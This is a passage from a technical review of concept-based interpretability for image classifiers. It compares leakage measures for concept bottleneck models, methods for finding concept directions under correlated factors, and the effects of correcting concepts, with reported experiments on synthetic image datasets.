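This result makes sense if the label predictor uses extra information encoded in the exact values of the concept predictions. Correcting a prediction fixes the concept but removes that information.

### Different families of models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared concept bottleneck models with concept whitening, autoencoders and two methods that find concepts using only class labels. They trained each type of model with independent concepts and with strongly correlated ones, five times per setting. For autoencoders, they first matched each concept to the dimension that predicts it best.

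Concept bottleneck models had the lowest impurity by both scores. Concept whitening also receives concept labels, but its OIS was at least as high as that of unsupervised methods. The two methods that use class labels did worse than some autoencoders trained without labels.

Autoencoders trained on pairs of related images had higher OIS but lower NIS than those trained on single images. Their codes were less informative about the concepts overall, so any subset of dimensions would tend to predict them less well. The lower NIS may therefore not mean better separation.

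The methods ranked similarly at low and high correlation, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take as evidence that the scores are robust to correlation. But the ranking could stay the same even if the scores became less sensitive, because strong correlation might make every model's proxies harder to detect without changing the order of the models.

### Leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information instead of trained networks. Their *concepts-task leakage* for concept $i$ is the extra information that the predicted concept $\hat c_i$ carries about the label $y$:

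$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Their *interconcept leakage* is the extra information that two predicted concepts share. With $J(u, v)$ for the mutual information of two variables divided by the geometric mean of their entropies, it is

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; J(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - J(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

The overall scores average these values over concepts and pairs of concepts. Parisini and colleagues estimate the information with a nearest-neighbour method.

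Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different baseline. They measure how much the predicted concepts reveal about the label when all the true concepts are already known:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

They estimate leakage by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together, then taking the difference between the two losses.

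For a single concept, the two approaches are related by

$$I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y) = I(\hat c_i; y \mid c_i) - I(c_i; y \mid \hat c_i).$$

The left side is the difference that Parisini and colleagues use. The first term on the right is the leaked information, and the second is the information lost because the prediction is imperfect. The two can cancel, so a poorly predicted concept can have a CTL of zero even if it leaks. Conditioning on the true concept, as Makonnen and colleagues do, leaves only the first term.

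If the true concepts determine the label, $H(y \mid c)$ is zero, so their measure reports no leakage whatever the outputs contain. This is true of the standard dSprites and Shapes3D tasks, so the measure would be zero even for the leaky models that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found there. It suits tasks with missing concepts or noisy labels, where information beyond the true concepts can help the model predict the label.

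The next table applies the definitions to a model that outputs concept 1 for both of two balanced concepts.

| Correlation | OIS | Interconcept leakage | Measure of Makonnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is always zero because the outputs contain nothing that the true concepts don't. Concepts-task leakage is also zero if both concepts are equally informative about the label. Interconcept leakage falls more slowly than the OIS as the correlation rises, so it is the better score for finding a proxy on correlated images. But it averages over all pairs, so with six concepts a single proxy at 0.89 would raise the average by only 0.02.

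### How the scores perform on generated data

Parisini and colleagues used the Shapes3D task, the dSprites task with a slightly different class rule, and the small dataset in which three Gaussian variables determine seven input numbers. They looked for pairs of models that ordinary accuracy could not distinguish. In one pair, trained on Shapes3D with concept weights of 0.1 and 0.01, both models predicted all the concepts and labels perfectly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with true values, the model with weight 0.1 lost no label accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in this pair and in two others. The OIS varied too much between repeated measurements to do so.

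They also scored hard models, whose label predictor trains on the true concepts and so cannot learn a code in the concept outputs. CTL and ICL were close to zero for these models, while the OIS was about as high as for some leaky ones. The NIS was high for all of them, as expected, because it does not subtract a baseline. When the hard outputs were nearly perfect, this was an easy test for CTL and ICL because the predicted and true concepts were almost the same.

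Next, the researchers trained 60 to 70 models per dataset and correlated each score with the label accuracy lost after correcting all the concepts. A higher correlation means the score predicts this loss better.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussian variables, weak correlation | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three Gaussian variables, strong correlation | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent factors | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
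| dSprites, strongest correlation | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, independent factors | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, strongest correlation | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Parisini and colleagues conclude that both of their scores consistently outperform the OIS. The table supports this for CTL, which is ahead on all six datasets, but ICL is ahead on only three and slightly behind on the other three. CTL has an advantage in this comparison because it measures information about the label, and the loss being predicted is a loss of label accuracy. All three scores predict this loss less well when the concepts are strongly correlated.

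Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on constructed data with no images or trained concept predictors. Some of the input features determined the true concepts, and others leaked into both the predicted concepts and the label. As they switched features from leaking to determining the true concepts, the measured leakage usually fell, as it should.

The result depended on which classifiers estimated the information. Boosted trees were the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative leakage estimates, which are impossible in theory. In a preliminary test with trained models, leakage fell as the weight on the concepts increased.

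### What makes models leak

Parisini and colleagues found the same effect of concept weight, but leakage stopped falling beyond a certain weight and never reached zero. Very high weights also made the models worse at learning the label. The minimum leakage was higher for logits than for probabilities. As the example of size and colour shows, a very small difference between two outputs is enough to carry information, and a higher weight can shrink the difference without removing it.

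Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons. On dSprites, the researchers removed two concepts that their class rule uses only for hearts. The remaining concepts identify the class of every square and ellipse but leave four possible classes for each heart, which limits accuracy to about 75%. If a model passes on soft values, training it to predict the class favors encoding the missing concepts in the values of the remaining ones.

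A label predictor that is too simple for the task also tends to increase leakage. When the class rule was nonlinear but the label predictor was linear, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. The concept outputs can then do part of the calculation that the label predictor cannot. On Shapes3D, soft models reached 99.8% label accuracy in this setting, while hard models reached 85.4%. With a suitable label predictor and a complete set of concepts, hard models were about as accurate as soft ones, so leakage did little to improve accuracy.

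### Clean concept scores and labels from the image

A leakage score can only detect information in the values used to compute it. Concept embedding models report a probability for each concept, but their label predictor receives a vector for each concept. Parisini and colleagues found that these vectors clustered by class label in every setting they tried. When concepts were given more weight in training, the leakage scores for the probabilities fell, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts. A tester who scored only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that the model had become easier to interpret.

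On the robot images of Skirzyński and colleagues, an energy-based concept bottleneck model bypasses the concept probabilities more directly. It uses the same image encoding to detect the concepts and, before any correction, to predict the label. Its concept probabilities could therefore have almost no leakage and still contribute nothing to the label prediction. With concept labels from CLIP, this model classified 83.8% of robots correctly. Correcting at most one concept per robot to its true value reduced this to 66.2%, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from the image encoding.

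Skirzyński and colleagues also used a test that needs no concept labels. They rounded a model's concept outputs to yes or no and measured label accuracy again. With automatically chosen or labelled concepts, accuracy generally fell by about as much as when they entered the true values, even though rounding changed none of the model's answers. They attribute this drop to leakage. However, rounding also removes uncertainty, since an output of 0.6 may mean only that a part is hard to see, so a small drop does not establish leakage.

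Concept predictions can also contain extra information that is not useful to the label predictor. Some test robots had foot types absent from training, and all the listed foot concepts were false for these robots. A linear or similar probe trained on the concept embedding model's vectors for these robots still distinguished pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on familiar foot types were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The vectors encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet differently, so a label predictor trained on familiar feet could not use that information reliably.

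### Minimal bottlenecks

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* changes the training objective to remove extra information. Standard training requires each output to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. The *minimal* concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for the squared distance between each output and a fixed target, such as +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. All large objects share the same target for size, so the penalty discourages the size output from varying with their colour.

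Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the outputs, which makes small differences harder to use. Probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 have logits of 3.5 and 4.6, so this noise often makes them indistinguishable.

The experiments used MPI3D and Shapes3D, with the object's shape as the label. Some factors were left out of the concepts by design. On Shapes3D, floor and wall colour helped determine the label, while orientation was irrelevant to it. On MPI3D, the two arm positions played these roles.

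For each omitted factor, they measured how much the model's outputs reduced uncertainty about it beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table gives this reduction and the label accuracy as percentages. All the models with concept labels predicted the concepts perfectly.

| Model | MPI3D: relevant factor | MPI3D: irrelevant factor | MPI3D: label accuracy | Shapes3D: relevant factors | Shapes3D: irrelevant factor | Shapes3D: label accuracy |
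|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concept labels | 35.0 | 11.3 | 100.0 | 45.5 | 42.7 | 100.0 |
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 28.1 | 7.4 | 99.9 | 18.1 | 20.6 | 100.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2 | 15.5 | 100.0 | 15.8 | 40.9 | 100.0 |
| Minimal model, low penalty | 10.7 | 0.0 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Minimal model, medium penalty | 6.7 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 32.2 |
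| Minimal model, high penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.1 |

With a high penalty, no measurable information about the omitted factors remained, and label accuracy fell to 25% and 30%. Two other designs that predict the label from hard concepts had almost the same accuracy, 24.2% and 29.7%. This is roughly the accuracy achievable from the concepts alone, so the standard model's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from information outside them.

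The low-penalty result on Shapes3D shows how a leakage score can be misleading. The outputs reveal little about floor and wall colour, but the model still predicts every label correctly. One explanation is that the outputs encode the object's shape directly from the image. Shape may reveal little about either colour individually, so measuring the two colours separately would miss this leakage. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues would detect it, because it measures information about the label itself.

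In practice, nobody has labels for the omitted factors, so the researchers checked whether scores based only on the concepts could replace this measurement. The OIS ranked the models in nearly the same order as the measured leakage, with rank correlations of 0.90 on MPI3D and 0.81 on Shapes3D. The DCI disentanglement score agreed less well, especially on Shapes3D, where the correlation had a magnitude of 0.57. The OIS therefore seems useful for comparing versions of a model, even though a score is hard to interpret on its own.

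### Exchanging concept predictors

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's swapping test pairs one model's concept predictor with another model's label predictor. It can reveal a code that only a model's own label predictor can use, without estimating any information. Their generated pictures each showed a single shape, with ten yes/no concepts for its shape, colour, size and position, and a label that depended on shape and colour. For each concept weight, they trained five models and tested all 20 mismatched pairs of concept and label predictors.

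| Weight on the concepts | Accuracy of original pairs | Accuracy of mismatched pairs | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the two lower weights, accuracy varied widely between mismatched pairs, probably because a few pairs happened to use similar codes.

In this experiment, ordinary concept accuracy would have revealed the problem. Four of the ten concepts are true in every picture, so always answering "absent" would be right 60% of the time, more often than the models at either lower weight. A harder test would use models like Parisini and colleagues' Shapes3D pair, which both predicted every concept correctly although only one relied on leakage.

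Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried to prevent private codes by training one concept predictor with five label predictors at once. Each label predictor received a different random subset of the concept outputs, so a code that suited only one of them was less useful. At a concept weight of 0.1, this raised the accuracy of mismatched pairs from 26.1% to 48.6%, and adding a penalty for relying on unreliable concepts raised it to 50.5%. At a weight of 0.01, accuracy was only 27.1% without the penalty and 29.5% with it. Raising the concept weight to 1 worked much better, giving mismatched pairs 100% accuracy even with ordinary joint training.

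## Concept directions in trained networks

Most networks have no layer of named concepts. To find out whether such a network represents size or colour, researchers look for a concept direction in the activations of one of its layers. They either fit the direction to labelled images or search without labels for directions that meet a mathematical criterion. Correlated factors cause problems for both approaches.

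### Directions from labelled images

The usual way to find a concept direction is to fit a linear classifier to a layer's activations on labelled probe images and take the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary. A simpler method subtracts the average activation for images without the concept from the average for images with it.

In a model with two units, correlation between size and colour gives both the mean-difference direction and the least-squares direction for size a colour component. One unit encodes size and the other colour. Each factor takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, and each unit adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5. If the factors have a correlation of $r$, the mean difference for size points along $(1, r)$, because large objects are redder than average. A least-squares classifier for size points along $(1.5 - r^2,\ 0.5r)$. It uses the colour unit because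 colour helps predict size when the size unit is noisy.

| Correlation | Tilt of the mean difference towards colour | Tilt of the classifier towards colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.5 | 27° | 11° |
| 0.8 | 39° | 25° |
| 1 | 45° | 45° |

The colour direction tilts towards size by the same amount. At a correlation of 0.8, the two mean differences are only 13° apart, although the factors are completely separate in the network. In this sketch, the mean difference is more prone to confounding by correlated concepts, whereas *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that it is less prone.

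The tilt comes entirely from the probe images, so a tester can remove it by using images in which size and colour vary independently. If the two mean differences still point in nearly the same direction, the network itself has merged the factors.

Even with independent probe images, the mean difference and a classifier can give different directions. Suppose that a change in size moves the activations along (1, 0) and a change in colour moves them along (0.6, 0.8). The mean difference for size is then (1, 0), and adding it to the activations changes only the size. When there is little noise, a classifier finds (0.8, −0.6), which distinguishes sizes correctly regardless of colour, but adding this direction raises size by 1.25 units and lowers colour by 0.75. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction. It defines a concept direction through pairs of images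 that differ in one concept, and notes that a classifier can separate a concept even if no consistent direction exists for editing it.

A classifier's success also needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), linear probes on dSprites had an $R^2$ of 0.42 for DINOv3, a large pretrained image network, and 0.16 for networks with random weights.

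### Red triangles in Elements

Researchers often use a concept direction to test whether a concept affects a network's decisions. The standard method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), checks for each image of a class whether a small step along the direction raises the network's score for that class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it does. Directions fitted to random images usually score about 0.5.

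TCAV counts only whether the class score rises, so a slight tilt in a concept direction can change the TCAV score a lot. Suppose the class in the two-unit sketch depends only on size. A step along the tilted colour direction also increases size a little, so colour gets a TCAV score of 1 at any positive correlation.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested whether correlated concepts have similar directions in *Explaining Explainability*, using three versions of Elements, the dataset of small coloured and textured shapes. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small positive similarity in the second. In the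 third, they were almost as similar as directions from repeated fits of the same concept.

The result for the third version may be weak evidence about the network. Each probe image for a concept contained four objects with that concept, in combinations the dataset allowed. The images for "red" and for "triangle" would therefore all have shown four red triangles, and the two directions would nearly coincide in any network. Probe images with red squares and blue triangles would test whether the network had merged the concepts.

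The second version also produced a questionable TCAV score. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores in the first version, but "red" also did in the second. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading because the network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. This rules out a network that recognises only red triangles, but the network could still treat red as additional evidence, since every red shape in that dataset is a triangle. Testing it on images of red striped squares would show whether it does.

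Directions for different colours often had negative similarity. This is expected, because an object has only one colour, so the direction for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green".

### Different layers and positions

A concept has a separate direction in each layer, and these can give conflicting results. Nicolson and colleagues call directions in two layers consistent if a step along the first, once passed through the network, has the same effect as a step along the second. They proved that this can hold for all activations only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first direction. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

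In Elements, classifiers for shape were more than 93% accurate in every layer the researchers used. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. To measure how common this is, the researchers scored each pair of concept and class from 0, if the layers split evenly between positive and negative, to 1, if all had the same sign. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet photographs. About 23% of the Elements scores were 0.5 or lower, so a result from one layer is weak evidence about the whole network.

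Position can become part of a concept direction in the same way as colour. When the probe images showed red objects only on the left, the resulting direction relied mostly on activations from the left of the image. With objects spread evenly, the average direction relied on all regions about equally.

Deliberately fitting concept directions to examples from one side of the image can be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", directions fitted to stripes or triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while those fitted to stripes or triangles on the right often scored no differently from random directions. The network had evidently learned that position matters for this class, which a single direction for "striped" would not have revealed.

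### Telling used concepts from correlated ones

Rane and colleagues tested importance scores on images from ToyBrains, a generator that draws simple shapes with 16 adjustable attributes. They defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the image. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, but 60 of them had a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15. The researchers determined the true importance of the 15 concepts that affected the image by measuring how much of the variation in each layer came from changing each concept.

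The comparison of methods used 90 trained networks, with 500 images and 30 concepts at a time. The linear probes' scores for irrelevant concepts were 8 to 12 times as high when concepts had a correlation of 0.6 as when they were uncorrelated. The probes correctly measure how easily a concept can be predicted from the activations, which is easier for correlated concepts, but a high score is not evidence that the network uses the concept.

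Their own method, ICON, analyses all the concepts and the class label together. It finds combinations of concepts that vary with the activations and measures how much variation each combination explains. When correlated concepts explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the strongest concept. Its scores for irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of at most 1.2. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the true importances and 1 is complete disagreement, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers tested, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives.

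Part of this advantage arises because true importance is defined as a share of variation, which ICON estimates directly, while probes and TCAV measure something else. ICON also gives all the shared credit to the strongest concept, which suits this dataset because the real cause is always more closely related to the image than its correlates are. If the labels for the real cause were noisy, ICON could credit a correlate instead.

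### Searching for directions without labels

Without labels, a search needs some other property that distinguishes the true factors from mixtures of them. Leemann and colleagues worked out when four such searches are guaranteed to succeed. They assume that the activations $e$ are a linear mixture of the factors $z$, so $e = Dz$ for some invertible matrix $D$. The search must find a matrix $M$ that undoes this mixing, up to the order and scale of the factors.

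| Criterion | Factors | Encoding in the network | Effect of the factors on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Orthogonal directions of equal scale | Any |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, at most one of them Gaussian | Any invertible linear mixture | Any |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Any distribution | Faithful encoder | Each factor changes different pixels |
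| Independent mechanisms | Any distribution | Faithful encoder | Orthogonal changes whose relative sizes vary |

PCA searches for orthogonal directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and ICA searches for directions along which they are independent. If the true factors are correlated, the correct directions satisfy neither criterion.

The other two criteria avoid this problem by using how each factor changes the image. In Shapes3D, for example, changing the floor colour alters different pixels from changing the wall colour, however often the two colours occur together. The researchers call this property disjoint mechanisms. Independent mechanisms are less restrictive because two factors may change the same pixels, as long as the changes are orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero.

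A tester usually has the network but not the program that made the images, so the network has to reflect the program's structure. A *faithful encoder* does this with activations that are an invertible linear mixture of the factors and don't respond to small image changes that the factors could not produce.

For a faithful encoder, the search can use the matrix $J$, which contains the derivative of each activation with respect to each pixel. The rows of $MJ$ show which pixels affect each candidate direction. For disjoint mechanisms, the search minimises

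$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|\,A A^{\top} - I\,\big\|^2,$$

where $A$ contains the absolute values of $MJ$, with each row scaled to length 1. The expression is zero only if no pixel affects two directions. For independent mechanisms, the search leaves out the absolute values, so positive and negative products can cancel.

Independent mechanisms need an extra condition to rule out mixtures of factors. Let $j_1$ and $j_2$ be the orthogonal pixel patterns of two factors. The dot product of their sum and their difference is $\|j_1\|^2 - \|j_2\|^2$, which is zero if both patterns have the same length. The mixed directions are then orthogonal and pass the test, just as the true ones do. If the lengths are 1 and 2 in another image, the dot product is −3 and the mixture fails. The theorem therefore requires two images between which each factor's squared length changes by a different ratio. The disjoint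 criterion doesn't need this condition, because the sum and difference always involve the same pixels.

### Where the searches succeed

Leemann and colleagues made two small datasets to check the theory. FourBars has three bars that change shade and one that moves vertically. Each factor changes different pixels, but the relative sizes of the changes never vary. ColorBar has a single bar that changes in colour, width and vertical position. These factors affect some of the same pixels, but the changes meet the conditions for independent mechanisms. The researchers computed exact faithful encoders and mixed their outputs with a random matrix. As predicted, only the disjoint criterion recovered the factors perfectly on FourBars, and only the independent criterion did on ColorBar.

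They then trained four types of autoencoder on Shapes3D, with one of three pairs of factors correlated at σ = 0.4. The disjoint criterion had the highest average DCI disentanglement score in 11 of the 12 cases and improved on the autoencoder's own axes by up to 29%. In the remaining case, a FactorVAE with orientation and size correlated, it lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.56. The average over all 12 cases rose only from 0.58 to 0.63, and several gains were smaller than the variation between training runs.

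These averages cover all six factors, so they understate the improvement for the correlated pair. For floor and wall colour alone, the autoencoders' own axes scored between 0.58 and 0.68, and the disjoint criterion raised the scores to between 0.75 and 0.87. The method therefore corrects much of the entanglement that correlation causes, at least for two colours that occupy separate regions.

It can't recover information that the network has lost. In another test with these two colours, the new methods kept a steady advantage over a β-VAE's axes up to a correlation of 0.85. Beyond that, the advantage disappeared, possibly because the autoencoder had merged the two colours. On photographs from MPI3D, the disjoint criterion improved on the axes in only 5 of 12 cases. The reconstructions of the arm and the object were blurry, so the codes may have contained little information about them.

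The results differed for the classifier that assigned Shapes3D images to eight classes. The table gives DCI scores for directions in its six-dimensional internal layer.

| Method | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.2 | No added correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own axes | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| PCA | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| ICA | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
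| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Without correlation, ICA scored far higher than the other methods. Training for classification groups the activations into clusters, a strongly non-Gaussian pattern that suits ICA. With correlated factors, ICA's score fell by about half and the disjoint criterion scored highest, although the criterion's lead over PCA at σ = 0.2 was within the margin of error. ICA's score partly recovered at σ = 0.1, perhaps because two almost identical factors behave like a single factor.

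Without labels, researchers usually can't tell whether the underlying factors are independent, so it is hard to choose a method. When the factors were correlated, even the best method scored only 0.44, which is too low to treat each direction as a separate concept.

Shapes3D does not fully meet the theory's assumptions. The object's colour and size affect some of the same pixels. Shape is a category, so an image has no derivative with respect to it. Hue is cyclic, so a linear encoding would need a sudden jump where the last hue meets the first. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely satisfy the conditions strictly. The proofs therefore show when the methods should work, but they don't guarantee the results on Shapes3D.

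### Penalising similar directions

If labels are available, another option is to fit all the directions together and penalise any similarity between them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \alpha\,\big\|CC^{\top} - I\big\|^2.$$

The first term measures how well the directions fit the labelled activations. Used alone, it gives the mean differences. Each row of $C$ is a concept direction of length 1, so the entries of $CC^{\top}$ are the cosines of the angles between directions. The second term is a penalty that is zero when every pair of directions is orthogonal, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The network does not change.

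They tested the method on FunnyBirds, a dataset of generated cartoon birds, with a controlled correlation between beaks and tails. Each of four beak types appeared with one particular tail 70% of the time and with each of two other tails 15% of the time. Two of the beaks shared a usual tail. If the four beaks are equally common, the correlation coefficient between a beak and its usual tail is 0.32 for these two beaks and 0.53 for the other two, which is weaker than "70%" may suggest.

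After 300 rounds of fitting, the directions were almost or completely orthogonal in both networks tested. Separability was measured by AUROC (also called AUC), with each image scored by its position along the direction. In most experiments, average AUROC rose at first and then settled slightly below its peak. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 labelled attributes, AUROC improved for some concepts and worsened for others. Very large values of $\alpha$ reduced AUROC sharply because the penalty then outweighed the fit to the labels.

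AUROC can't measure whether a direction has become specific to its concept if the test images contain the same correlation. When a beak direction responds partly to the tail, that response raises its AUROC, so removing it could lower the score. A better test would use birds with independently chosen beaks and tails, which the generator can produce.

In editing tests on CelebA, Erogullari and colleagues added the original "necktie" direction to an image generator's internal representation, and moustaches and glasses appeared along with the necktie. The orthogonal direction added the necktie with less effect on other features, but the evidence is a few example images.

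In a second, quantitative test, the researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box appeared more often on images with a timestamp. The network learned to use the timestamp to predict hair colour. Removing the original timestamp direction from its activations improved accuracy slightly on images with timestamps but reduced it significantly on clean images. When the orthogonal direction was removed instead, the network did well on both.

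### When directions should not be orthogonal

In the two-unit sketch, orthogonalisation recovers the true axes, because the directions for size and colour tilt towards each other by the same amount. It fails if the size unit responds twice as strongly as the colour unit. At a correlation of 0.8, the mean difference for size is then 22° from its axis and the one for colour is 58° from its own, so the closest orthogonal pair is 18° off the true axes. These directions would get a perfect orthogonality score, but a step along the size direction would also reduce redness.

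A network may also encode independent factors along directions that are not orthogonal, such as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example. Making these directions orthogonal would introduce an error. Leemann and colleagues consider orthogonal encoding unlikely in practice, which is one reason they prefer ICA to PCA when factors are independent.

Mutually exclusive concepts are a clearer case. If a network represents three equally common colours symmetrically, the mean differences for "red", "green" and "blue" have cosines of −0.5 with one another. A step towards red should reduce green and blue, but making the directions orthogonal removes this relationship. The standard orthogonality penalty applies to every pair of concepts, including pairs of beak types in FunnyBirds, even though each bird has only one beak. Erogullari and colleagues also offer a version that weights pairs differently,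 which could exempt such concepts.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives some theoretical support for orthogonality between different factors. For yes/no concepts, it proves a result about linear classifiers trained on a limited set of concept combinations. If these classifiers recognise every concept in all combinations, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on, then the network's representation must be a sum of one part per concept, with orthogonal directions for different concepts.

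Uselis and colleagues found only part of this structure in large pretrained networks, and networks with more of it tended to generalise better to new combinations. A network trained on correlated factors may fail on unseen combinations, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it. Adding a penalty afterwards to make its concept directions orthogonal would not make it generalise, because the penalty changes only the directions. A safer approach is to fit the directions on images with independent factors and measure the angles between them. On generated images, a tester can then take a step along one direction and check whether the other factors stay the same.

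## What happens when people correct the concepts

Interventions can correct a concept bottleneck model's labels and test what its predicted concepts mean. If the output for "large" contains only the object's size, replacing a wrong value with the right one gives the label predictor better information, so the labels should improve on average. If they get worse, the output probably contained something else that the label predictor was using. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls intervention an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly.

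If correcting one concept makes the label wrong, that does not prove the model's concept outputs mean something other than their names, because two errors can cancel. Suppose the label is whether an object's size and colour match, with large red and small blue counting as matches. A model that mistakes a large red object for a small blue one still gets the label right. If a person corrects only the size, the label predictor receives "large" and "blue" and gets the label wrong. Correlated concepts make such double errors more likely, since a model that infers size from colour can get both wrong by misreading the colour. Correcting every concept removes these errors, so a tester should also report the result of doing so.

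The number of errors people can correct also depends on the test images. If a model infers size from colour, it gets size wrong five times as often on an uncorrelated test set as on the 45/5 mix.

### Correcting one of two correlated concepts

Suppose the label is whether the object is large. The training images follow the 45/5 mix, and the model infers size from colour. Its label predictor is a logistic regression trained on the model's concept predictions, and it turns a weighted sum of them into a probability. A test image shows a large blue object.

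1. The model predicts "small" and "blue".
2. In training, "small" always came with "blue" and "large" with "red", so the data did not show which prediction mattered. Standard regularisation favours small weights and splits the weight equally between them.
3. Both predictions count against the label, which gets a probability of 10%.
4. A person changes "small" to "large" and leaves "blue", which is correct.
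5. The two inputs now cancel, and the probability rises only to 50%.

After the person corrects the size, which alone determines the label, the model still does not clearly favor any label. The label predictor never received the combination "large and blue" in training. If it had been trained on the true concepts instead, it would have put nearly all its weight on size, and the correction would have fixed the label.

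Partial corrections can describe impossible objects. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that these models usually split a factor with several values, such as colour, into separate yes/no concepts. If a person switches on "red" and leaves "blue" on, the label predictor receives a description of an object with two colours. Espinosa Zarlenga avoids this on CUB by sorting the 112 attributes into 28 groups of mutually exclusive concepts and correcting a whole group at once.

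### Models that pass a correction on

Some models deliberately use correlations between concepts, so that correcting one concept updates the others. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler. If a person corrects the bird's main colour to yellow, a yellow crown should also become more likely, but a standard model leaves the crown prediction unchanged.

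Their model predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the concepts' logits, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It draws yes/no values from this distribution and passes only those to the label predictor, which limits leakage. When a person corrects concept 1, the model moves its logit to a new value $\eta_1'$ and updates the mean for concept 2:

$$\bar\mu_2 = \mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\Sigma_{11}}\,(\eta_1' - \mu_1).$$

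Suppose the mean logits are −1 for a yellow body and −0.5 for a yellow crown, both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. The model sets $\eta_1'$ by moving the body's logit as far towards the correct answer as a 99% confidence region allows. Here that is 2.58, which takes it from −1 to 1.58. The crown's mean logit then rises by 0.8 × 2.58, from −0.5 to 1.56. At the centre of the distribution, the probability of a yellow crown rises from 38% to 83%.

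Koh and colleagues' method sets the logit of a confirmed concept to the 95th percentile of the training logits. If the predicted logit were already higher, using this method here would lower it and push the related concepts in the wrong direction.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) justifies such designs on the practical ground that correlated concepts may otherwise need several corrections. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two alternatives, energy-based models and models that pass corrections along a causal graph. Its own model also links the concepts to residual variables, which hold information the concepts lack.

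Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested their model on synthetic data with a known covariance. Each of the 50,000 samples had 100 concepts and, instead of an image, 1,500 input values. They drew the concepts' logits from a Gaussian whose covariance was $WW^\top + D$, where $W$ is a random 100-by-10 matrix and $D$ adds a little independent variation to each concept. A concept was true if its logit was at least zero. A random network turned the logits into inputs, and a random linear function of the concepts determined the label.

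In this recipe, ten hidden variables account for about 95% of the logits' variance. Any two concepts are usually only weakly correlated, but several corrections together provide a lot of information about the remaining concepts.

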